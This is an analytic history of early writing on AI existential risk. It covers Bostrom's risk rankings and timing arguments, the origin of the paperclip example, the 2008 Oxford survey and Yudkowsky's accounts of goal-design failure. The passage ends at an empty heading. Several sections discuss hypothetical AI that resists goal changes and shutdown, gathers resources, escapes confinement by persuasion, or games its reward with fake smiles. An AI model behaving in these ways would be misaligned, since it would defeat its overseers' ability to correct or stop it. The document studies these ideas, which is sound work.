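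Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is four sentences long. He wrote that we might make a mistake and give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He ends by referring readers to Yudkowsky for more.

Bostrom gives one sentence to the second shriek, "flawed superintelligence," in which a machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. The first and third shrieks are related to it. In the first, a human mind copied into a computer improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. In the third, a repressive world government comes to power, possibly by controlling the first superintelligence. Bostrom thought a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, the version familiar from the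 mass media, was extremely unlikely.

### The 25% figure

Bostrom described two ways to estimate humanity's chances. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The sum works if each *p* is the chance that its disaster is the one that ends our prospects. If each *p* is instead the chance that the disaster would happen without the others, the sum counts some futures more than once. For example, ten independent risks of 10% each add up to 100%, but there is still a 35% chance of avoiding all ten. Bostrom gave only his rankings and never put numbers into the sum.

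The indirect way uses general facts about the world rather than guesses about particular technologies. For example, we see no sign of alien civilisations. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the "Great Filter". If it is still ahead of us, most civilisations like ours may destroy themselves. Bostrom thought it could just as well be behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, so we can infer little from the silence. But finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make an early filter less likely.

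Our long survival so far isn't very reassuring either, because even if disasters wiped out life on most planets, anyone able to think about the risk would be living on a planet where life had survived.

Bostrom also used his simulation argument to reason that if we aren't living in a simulation, either civilisations like ours almost never become posthuman or almost no posthuman civilisation runs large numbers of simulations of its ancestors. He considered this pessimistic because it rules out many of the good futures people imagine.

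Bostrom also suspected a "good-story bias". Films often show heroes defeating an army of robots but almost never show humanity suddenly going extinct, so people may find that outcome less plausible than they should.

Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that it "would be misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He said he didn't have room to explain in detail how the indirect arguments contributed. He had already called the evidence on bias ambiguous and said that the Great Filter gave at most subtle hints. None of the indirect arguments yields a number, so the 25% is a judgement that nobody else can recalculate. He set no date for the disaster, although he was mostly concerned with the next couple of centuries. He added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention, so his practical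 advice hardly depends on the 25%.

Bostrom's 25% covers every kind of existential disaster, so quoting it as his estimate of the danger from AI would be a serious misreading. He gave no number for AI, and Oxford's first AI-specific figure came in 2008. His ranking does imply a loose limit. If three other bangs were at least as likely as badly programmed superintelligence, then superintelligence could account for at most a quarter of the total probability of a bang. If that total were 25%, AI's share would be about 6% at most, not counting the shrieks.

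### Maxipok and the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", which he shortened to "maxipok". An okay outcome is any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. A collapse of the vacuum of space could destroy us at any moment whatever we do, so the worst possible result of every action is extinction. Maximin would therefore imply that everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

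Bostrom granted that there are other moral aims, but he wanted the rule to draw effort away from what he called feel-good projects, because people who reduce existential risk have no rescued victims to thank them. He thought a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risk but very little if spent on world peace.

To apply maxipok, a donor needs to know how much each project would change the probability of disaster, which a ranking of risks doesn't show. Spending on a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may do less good than spending on a small one that a few telescopes could help with. Bostrom did list some programmes against specific risks, including government funding for more asteroid mapping, a public watchdog to review dangerous physics experiments, and health agencies that monitor epidemics and stockpile medicines. He noted the large literature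 on nuclear war, and called for a global strategy against nanotechnology arms races and the slow evolutionary whimper. He listed nothing for AI, which he had ranked six places above asteroids. He could have suggested research on Friendly AI, since he had already cited Yudkowsky's work on it.

Bostrom's advice on AI comes under another heading, "differential technological development". He didn't expect bans on profitable technologies to hold, so he wanted governments to influence which technologies came first. He wanted them to try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that vaccines, for example, would arrive before new biological weapons. He thought other states might have to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology.

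Although Bostrom thought AI was one of the likeliest causes of human extinction, he counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and help develop defences against nanotechnology. His main reservation was that it might be important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

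### Choosing the machine's goal

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a six-page paper that Bostrom published in a conference volume in 2003, is mostly about how to choose a superintelligence's goals. He called it a "cartoonish sketch". Susan Schneider reprinted it in her 2009 philosophy anthology, which FHI (2015) listed on its website.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence need not have human motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might equally want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he described a scenario in which a well-meaning team makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

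It may seem odd that such a clever machine wouldn't come to see its goal as silly. Bostrom's answer was that it would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already had. If its top goal is X, it compares how much X it can expect in each case:

E(X | keep wanting X) > E(X | start wanting Y)

A superintelligence that wants X will therefore keep wanting X. Bostrom compared this to friendship. Someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you was never your friend, because a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. Much the same reasoning leads Yudkowsky's AI with three supergoals to stop its programmers from deleting one. Bostrom saw this mainly as good news, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. But a superintelligence that starts out wanting to make paperclips would not deliberately give up that goal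 either.

The argument covers only deliberate changes, so a machine could still lose its goal through a fault. It also requires the machine to have a definite top goal. Bostrom doubted that people have one but thought a superintelligence could, and he saw the prospect of keeping it friendly as a good reason to build it with one.

Bostrom wanted a superintelligence's top goal to be philanthropy, with benefits for all humans and probably many animals. If it could provide enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so he thought making sure everyone got a share mattered more than arguing about how large each should be. He worried that the developers might build it to serve only themselves or whoever was paying them.

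A subtler danger is a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Goal stability makes this danger worse, because a machine that protects its goal will do so even if the goal is slightly wrong. Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence to work out what we really meant, or how we would judge the results if we had thought about them for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. This is close to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI treat its stated goal as a guess. But Yudkowsky had tried to design a goal system that would accept correction, and Bostrom didn't explain how his machine would come to accept correction.

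### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom ended *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by asking whether to speed up or delay superintelligence. He argued that if it is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect them from the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive it without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence too. He concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

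Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the overall chance of survival is 80%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, and the chance is 90% × 80%, or 72%.

This assumes that *s* is the same in both cases. If the extra years allowed researchers to make superintelligence safer, its chance of turning out well would rise to *s′*, and waiting would be better whenever *n* × *s′* is greater than *s*. In the example, the delay would have to raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to more than 89%. That isn't obviously impossible for a field that hardly existed in 2003. Bostrom did ask for "great care", but he didn't consider how much speed to give up for it, which I think is the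 biggest gap in the argument.

The case for haste also depends on how soon nanotechnology would arrive, so it needed an estimate of that, which Bostrom didn't give. More than twenty years later, nobody has built the self-replicating robots that he put at the top of his list, while AI has advanced enormously. Anyone who had rushed to build superintelligence for this reason would have given up time for safety research in order to avoid a danger that still hasn't come. Bostrom couldn't have known that in 2003, and a superintelligence might also help against other threats, such as engineered viruses.

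Yudkowsky had told the Extropians list, in a message quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to reach superintelligence, and that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%, and gave this as the reason he wasn't "being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". Burkhead (1999) quoted the same dates in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* on 29 March 1999, so the argument was circulating at least two years before Bostrom first wrote his paper. By July 2000, in *Re: No nanotech before AI*, Yudkowsky was describing a slower course for nanotechnology, in which the first materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram and the price would fall about tenfold each year.

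### Bostrom's later views on timing

"Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom also published in 2003, supports the opposite conclusion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarised its argument that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. That conclusion depends on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last for billions of years, it loses comparatively little by starting late.

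Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching the machine against the other dangers that build up while people wait, a comparison that was missing in 2003. In Bostrom's summary, the best moment to launch is when safety's proportional rate of improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. So if other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would be worth waiting as long as another year's work raised the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

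Bostrom's 2026 working paper, whose abstract appeared that February in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposed that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is now, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

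(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Most of this comes from the assumption of 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allowed for waiting while safety improves. In his basic model, it is best to launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), *m₁* is the rate after success (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait a little over nine years. Starting from 20%, they should wait about eight months, and starting from 5% they should launch at once.

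More elaborate versions of the model favour a brief pause after developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and before they fully deploy it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programmes or becoming permanent, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

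Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. I think his reading fits the first half of the slogan, but the second half is a call for a delay that many accelerationists would resist. The paper's argument depends mostly on the person-affecting view. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, an online forum, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this view was correct or the one he would endorse all things considered. In the paper's introduction, he left the impersonal analysis for future work that "might never get done".

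Bostrom has thus recommended speed for two different reasons. In 2003 he hoped to save humanity from nanotechnology, and in 2026 he was considering people who would otherwise die of old age and disease. The second reason already appeared in a 2002 footnote to *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that if a good future has to include many of the people alive today, then the deaths of 150,000 people a day are part of an ongoing disaster. He left open whether a good future has to include them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his 2014 book, he also noted in that book that the person-affecting view favours speed.

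### What Bostrom took from Yudkowsky

Bostrom's 2002 entry on badly programmed superintelligence closely matches parts of *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that "we could mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal", which is the failure Yudkowsky called a subgoal stomp. His example of a superintelligence that consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem is the Riemann story, though he doesn't name the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky may not have invented the story, since he said he kept hearing versions of it from sceptics.

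Yudkowsky had already discussed this sort of mistake on 18 March 2000. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he told the Extropians that even simple planning programs could avoid using a subgoal that interferes with a supergoal, and that a superintelligence was unlikely to reason that way. Bostrom's short entry describes the failure but leaves out this reassurance.

Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's draft again in an appendix about the evolutionary whimper. He thought that avoiding it might require a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. In version 1.0, Yudkowsky described something similar, a "Sysop" that would act as an operating system for the solar system and stop anyone from harming others. Bostrom also thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments on his paper.

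In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom said that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, citing *Creating Friendly AI*. He also cited Yudkowsky's "AI Box Experiment" as preliminary evidence that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out. Yudkowsky played the AI in this role-playing game, so the results are better evidence about how persuadable the human guards were than about any machine.

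Existential risk studies and Friendly AI were therefore connected from the start. In 2002 Bostrom added the list of other dangers, the attempt at probabilities and the moral rule, but he relied on Yudkowsky for how an AI disaster would work. By 2003 he was writing about goal design himself. Yudkowsky had already given odds on human survival in 1999, and they were far worse than Bostrom's. Both men concluded that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could kill everyone. But Bostrom had read Yudkowsky, and they belonged to the same small circle, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for that conclusion than if a philosopher and an AI designer had reached it independently.

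### Who first used paperclips

Yudkowsky sent the earliest known message that uses the paperclip example. On 11 March 2003 he told the Extropians list that he was worried about a hostile AI with no human qualities, only intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom's paper used the example without crediting anyone. It was on the programme of a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and it appeared on his website about a week later, but he must have written it some time before the conference, possibly before March.

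Yudkowsky believes he used it even earlier, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message. No public answer has turned up. An edit to the *Paperclip maximizer* page on LessWrong's wiki replaced the statement that Bostrom first described the idea with one about conversations between the two men around 2003. A later edit, on the Alignment Forum copy, credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

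People also disagree about what the paperclip example means. It is usually told as a story about a machine that takes a request to make paperclips too far. According to Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine that ended up with a goal that looks completely arbitrary to us, although its makers gave it a different one. Researchers now call this an inner alignment failure; in an outer alignment failure, the makers specify the wrong goal. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the usual reading. The discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* opens with puzzlement at his complaint, because nearly every introduction to AI risk used that reading. Bostrom's paper is closer to the usual reading, since he blamed a mistake in designing the goal system, but nobody in it asks for paperclips either.

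## 2008: both accounts in one Oxford book

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book about catastrophes of every kind that included Yudkowsky's account of AI. Its editors were Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer at the observatory in Belgrade. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) dated the idea for the book to a visit Cirkovic made to Oxford in 2004. Bostrom was a research fellow at the time of the visit and was running an institute by the time the book came out.

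### The Future of Humanity Institute

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift until then. Bostrom already knew Martin and had heard about the plan from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher. A small part of the gift funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and was enough to employ a few people for three years.

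Anders Sandberg, another former Extropian, was one of the first people Bostrom hired. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) called it surprising that the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer research that has a track record and fits within one discipline. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was funding, and felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. They discussed and worried about AI, but it was not yet a core part of their published research.

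The book suited an institute in that position. Few academics could have contributed to a volume on AI alone, but there were plenty of specialists in asteroids, epidemics and nuclear weapons.

### One chapter among many

Bostrom and Cirkovic used "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. A flu pandemic that killed 10 million people would qualify, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 would not. They left the range in between vague. Existential risks, as Bostrom had defined them in 2002, became the most severe risks in this wider class.

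They argued for studying such different dangers together because attention is scarce and prevention is expensive. People who look at one risk at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or adopt a precaution that makes another risk worse. About twenty-five contributors covered natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, climate change, biological weapons, totalitarian government, nanotechnology and the collapse of society. One chapter, of about 36 pages, covered AI.

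The editors sorted the hazards into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. They put AI under unintended consequences and nanotechnology under hostile acts. They admitted that such choices were often arbitrary, but their placement of AI matches Yudkowsky's view that an AI disaster is most likely to come from a well-meaning person who builds the wrong kind of AI.

Bostrom and Cirkovic also had to justify a book with chapters on both asteroids and machines that didn't exist. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact from craters and from the asteroids they have already tracked. Nobody has similar evidence for a biological attack or a world dictatorship. The editors thought it would be "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks with good data, because that would leave out some of the largest. They compared the situation to a cave that may have a lion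 in it, where it is sensible to stay out until you know whether it does.

In the foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees wrote several pages about nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology but only a few lines about AI. He repeated Good's remark that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people need to make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He suggested that readers keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction, which is a fair indication of how far a sympathetic senior scientist would go in 2008.

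### The conference survey

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched the book at a conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The speakers included a CERN physicist, a NASA scientist and a global security researcher. FHI's provisional programme listed Yudkowsky's talk, "Rationally Considering the End of the World", for the first full morning.

During the conference, the organisers used an informal questionnaire to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answer to each question in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

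| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
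| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI ties with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, although participants thought it less likely than most of the other causes to kill a million people. AI is also the only risk whose estimate doesn't drop from the question about a billion deaths to the one about extinction. For nuclear war the estimate drops from 10% to 1%, and for natural pandemics from 5% to 0.05%. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. One would expect this from people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's picture, in which the machine pursues its goal until it runs out of matter. But the medians can't prove that participants thought this, because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next.

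If the eight causes were independent of one another, the chance of avoiding extinction from all of them would be the product of the chances of avoiding each:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16%

This is close to the 19% that participants gave for all causes. Because some of the listed causes overlap, the similarity doesn't show that participants were consistent or that they left about 3% for everything missing from the list. "All wars" includes nuclear wars and could include wars fought with nanotechnology or engineered germs. The median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is even higher than the median for extinction by war of any kind, which makes sense only if participants expected someone to use those weapons outside a war, or were not comparing their answers.

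Medians also don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. If three people each gave a different disaster a 9% chance and the other two no chance, all three would put the total risk at 9%, but the median for each disaster would be zero. The conference answers could hide a disagreement like this, or the reverse, so the combined 16% may not be anyone's opinion.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people had meant a blank as zero, as they may have. They also expected several biases, including the tendency to judge something likelier when examples come easily to mind, and "unpacking" bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when it is listed separately. They didn't report how many people answered or what the respondents worked on. People who attend a four-day conference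 on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most people are, and these participants had been listening to talks on the risks they were rating.

Sandberg (2008) was franker in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, which he posted on his blog four days after the conference. He wrote that nearly every disagreement at the conference had been about probability in some form, and that asking people for likelihoods invites them to confuse how probable something is with how much it concerns them. He listed superintelligence among the top worries, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons and disasters nobody had thought of yet, while no one was worried about physics experiments. He also thought the risks from AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology were still small, which left time to work out safeguards.

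Despite the shared 5%, the survey's participants made conflicting suggestions for policymakers. Some wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get them first.

Three estimates already existed, but each was for a different risk, and none was for the same risk as the conference's 19% by 2100. In *The End of the World*, Leslie had put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30%. Spread evenly, that is roughly 7% per century, well below the conference's figure, though Leslie didn't claim that the risk was spread evenly. Rees, in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. That implies a risk of at least 50%, but it includes collapses that leave survivors. Bostrom's 25% had no date and included disasters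 that kill nobody.

They also aren't independent of each other. Bostrom had learned from Leslie's book, Rees wrote the foreword to Bostrom's book, and the conference was Bostrom's own. The survey did add a separate figure for AI, whereas Bostrom had only placed AI in a ranking.

### A chapter without odds

Unlike the survey, the book's chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, contains no such figure. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that AI was probably the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. There are no actuarial statistics for it, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no well-confirmed theory that could rule out a disaster, as there is for accidents in physics experiments. He thought this made AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less".

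The survey doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, since it recorded opinions and he was talking about data. But printing 5% for AI in the same column as 0.05% for natural pandemics makes the two estimates look equally well founded, even though only pandemics have past cases to count. Yudkowsky's inference also needs care, because without data nobody can prove that the risk is small or that it is large. He did make a judgement of likelihood later in the chapter, where he called sudden jumps in machine intelligence "the dominant probability", and much of his advice depends on that judgement.

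Yudkowsky asked readers to start with his other chapter in the book, on biases in people's judgement of risk. In the AI chapter, the bias that most concerned him was the habit of picturing every mind as human. He described a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said firmly that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God saving people, they described him in one place, doing one thing at a time. A separate group read the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake a little less often. The experiment is good evidence that people give machines a human sort of attention, but it didn't test whether they give them human motives, which was the point Yudkowsky's argument most needed to support.

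He gave the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to another common mistake, which is to assume that an AI will do something because it can. In his example, someone reasons that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. The argument doesn't explain why the superintelligence would want to bake them. He found the same gap in arguments that AI will wipe us out, or cure diseases, because it could.

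The computer scientist Steve Omohundro filled part of that gap the same year. In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, he argued that a sufficiently advanced AI with almost any goal would tend to improve itself, protect its goal from change, avoid being switched off and gather resources, unless its designers took steps to prevent this. Even a robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. These drives are much the same as the convergent subgoals of *Creating Friendly AI*, but Omohundro derived them from the economists' theory of rational choice, and his paper was short enough to cite. His conclusion holds for an AI that plans ahead to maximise something, but a system that only answers questions needn't have any of these drives.

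### What Yudkowsky had changed since 2001

By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer stood by much of *Creating Friendly AI*. He later asked readers of his personal website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His Oxford chapter didn't mention the document. In a draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2006), he wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject, but he or the editors cut the remark before publication.

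One change was in whose wishes the AI should serve. In 2001 the AI was to work out what its programmers had been trying to tell it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which the Singularity Institute published in 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that it instead work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

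Yudkowsky explained the idea with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky hoped to apply the same correction to mistakes much harder to spot, including moral ones. He also wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else, and to give people less reason to fight over who wrote the goals.

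Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2003. Neither he nor Yudkowsky could say how to work out what people would want. People's improved wishes may not agree on much, and different ways of "improving" a person may lead to different wishes. Yudkowsky left the proposal out of the 2008 chapter, so the chapter explains why choosing a goal is hard but doesn't offer one.

His attitude to mathematics had changed even more. In 2001 he had distrusted formal methods, but in 2008 he took chip design as his model. Engineers can't repair a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so they first prove that the design is correct. A person chooses the steps of the proof, and a simple program checks every one. He suggested that an AI might do both, proving before each change to its own code that the new version would keep the old goal. A proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with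 ten, so the goal could survive any number of rewrites. He didn't work the idea out, but unlike the 2001 safeguards, it points towards research that mathematicians could do.

Yudkowsky had also stopped writing about supergoals and subgoals and instead used the term "optimization process", meaning any system that hits a small target in a very large space of possibilities. For example, when a friend drives you to the airport through a strange city, you can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. The term also covers natural selection, which has no explicit goals, so it doesn't depend on the hand-built goal system he had assumed in 2001.

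Yudkowsky borrowed Bostrom's framework for existential risk and some of his vocabulary. He used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, the categories of bangs, shrieks and whimpers, and the point that people expect the future to make a good story. In 2002, Bostrom had borrowed Yudkowsky's account of how an AI could cause a disaster.

### Philosophical failure

The chapter replaces the five failures of 2001 with two broad kinds. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that nobody would benefit even if it worked perfectly. A technical failure is a program that doesn't do what its author thinks it does. Yudkowsky called these categories "informal" and "fuzzy", and a project can fail in both ways.

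To illustrate philosophical failure, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who build an AI to bring about their favourite political system, such as communism. He wrote that many early supporters of communism were honest and intelligent people who expected it to make workers' lives easier and happier, and who had no Soviet Union to learn from. Their intentions were good, but they were wrong about what would happen. He meant the point to apply to libertarians and everyone else too.

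Support for a political system combines a value, such as wanting people to be happy, with a prediction that the system will make them happy. An AI that holds the value can revise the prediction if the evidence contradicts it. But if the programmers mistakenly make the system itself the AI's goal, rather than a means to happiness, the AI has no reason to reconsider and will keep imposing the system however miserable people become.

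Yudkowsky wrote that if Charles Babbage had somehow built an intelligent machine before Copernicus, it need not have believed for ever that the Sun goes round the Earth, provided its makers understood how to learn from evidence better than they understood astronomy. Similarly, a programmer who wants a machine to play chess better than he does can't choose its moves himself, because it would then play only as well as he does. He has to give it the aim of winning and let it search for moves. He can no longer predict its next move, but he can still predict who will win.

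This is the 2001 subgoal stomp in a more persuasive form. Yudkowsky had said that only a fool would make the mathematician's proof the top goal, but many clever people would put their politics there. The remedy works only for mistakes about facts. If the programmers have the value itself wrong, for instance by counting only happiness, more evidence won't correct it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was supposed to solve that problem.

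### Technical failure

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then sorted the other 100 photographs without error. But when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

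Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, because he couldn't find a first-hand report. It shows how such a failure would work but isn't evidence that one happened. The researchers in the story held back half of their pictures for the test, but this precaution didn't help because the test pictures had the same flaw as the training pictures.

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted to give intelligent machines an unconditional love of people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smile. If it did,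 a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

While such a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by doing helpful things, so it appears to work. Once it can build anything, it can get smiles much more easily by making pictures of them than by making people happy. The programmers would first see signs of trouble when the AI was already too clever for them to correct. Yudkowsky thought this made technical failure especially dangerous. It also weakens his 2001 hope that small, harmless mistakes would come first and give warning.

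After reading a draft, Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward. It separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky himself did. A primitive network that confused tanks with clouds therefore proved nothing about the framework.

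In an email to several mailing lists on 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky said that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published the passage he wanted to quote. He argued that the problem applied generally to learning from examples and rewards, and that anyone could answer a criticism by appealing to a "different algorithm" without saying how it would avoid the problem. Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky hadn't demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples. They were still arguing over the same sentences more than a week later.

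One bad classifier doesn't show that every learning system will fail, so Hibbard was right to ask for a general argument. But the tank story contains the start of one. Any limited set of examples fits more than one rule, and making the algorithm more powerful doesn't by itself ensure that it learns the rule the trainer had in mind. Hibbard therefore needed to explain what would pick out the right rule.

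In a later version of his design, which Yudkowsky described in the printed footnote, the machine would learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement, and its actions would be rewarded accordingly. People could then tell the machine that a smiley face doesn't count. This would help as long as they were able to object, but a machine that can manufacture smiles can probably manufacture agreement too.

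The smiling faces also show how little separates the two kinds of failure. If Hibbard's machine had a perfect detector that only a truly happy human could satisfy, the technical failure would be gone, but the machine might still keep everybody permanently drugged.

### "Surely the AI will know"

Many people respond to these stories by saying that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know what we meant. Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't review its code and reject it if it seems wrong, because "the code *is* the AI." An AI that wants smiley faces may understand that its makers wanted happy people, just as a person can understand that evolution "wanted" sex to produce children and still use contraception. That understanding changes the AI's behaviour only if something in the code makes it care about what its makers wanted.

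Programmers have an old joke about an instruction called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to write code that takes into account whether its programmers made a mistake, but he saw this as a large technical problem in its own right. Someone who defined DWIM as satisfying the programmer might end up with an AI that wanted to rewire the programmer's brain, as happened in the comic dialogues of 2001.

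The reply answers the usual form of the objection, which assumes that a system that knows what people want will obey them. It is weaker against the claim that a system's understanding of human wishes could itself serve as the goal, because the system's intelligence would then help it do what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, but he complained that Hibbard's proposal included no such mechanism.

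### A sudden jump

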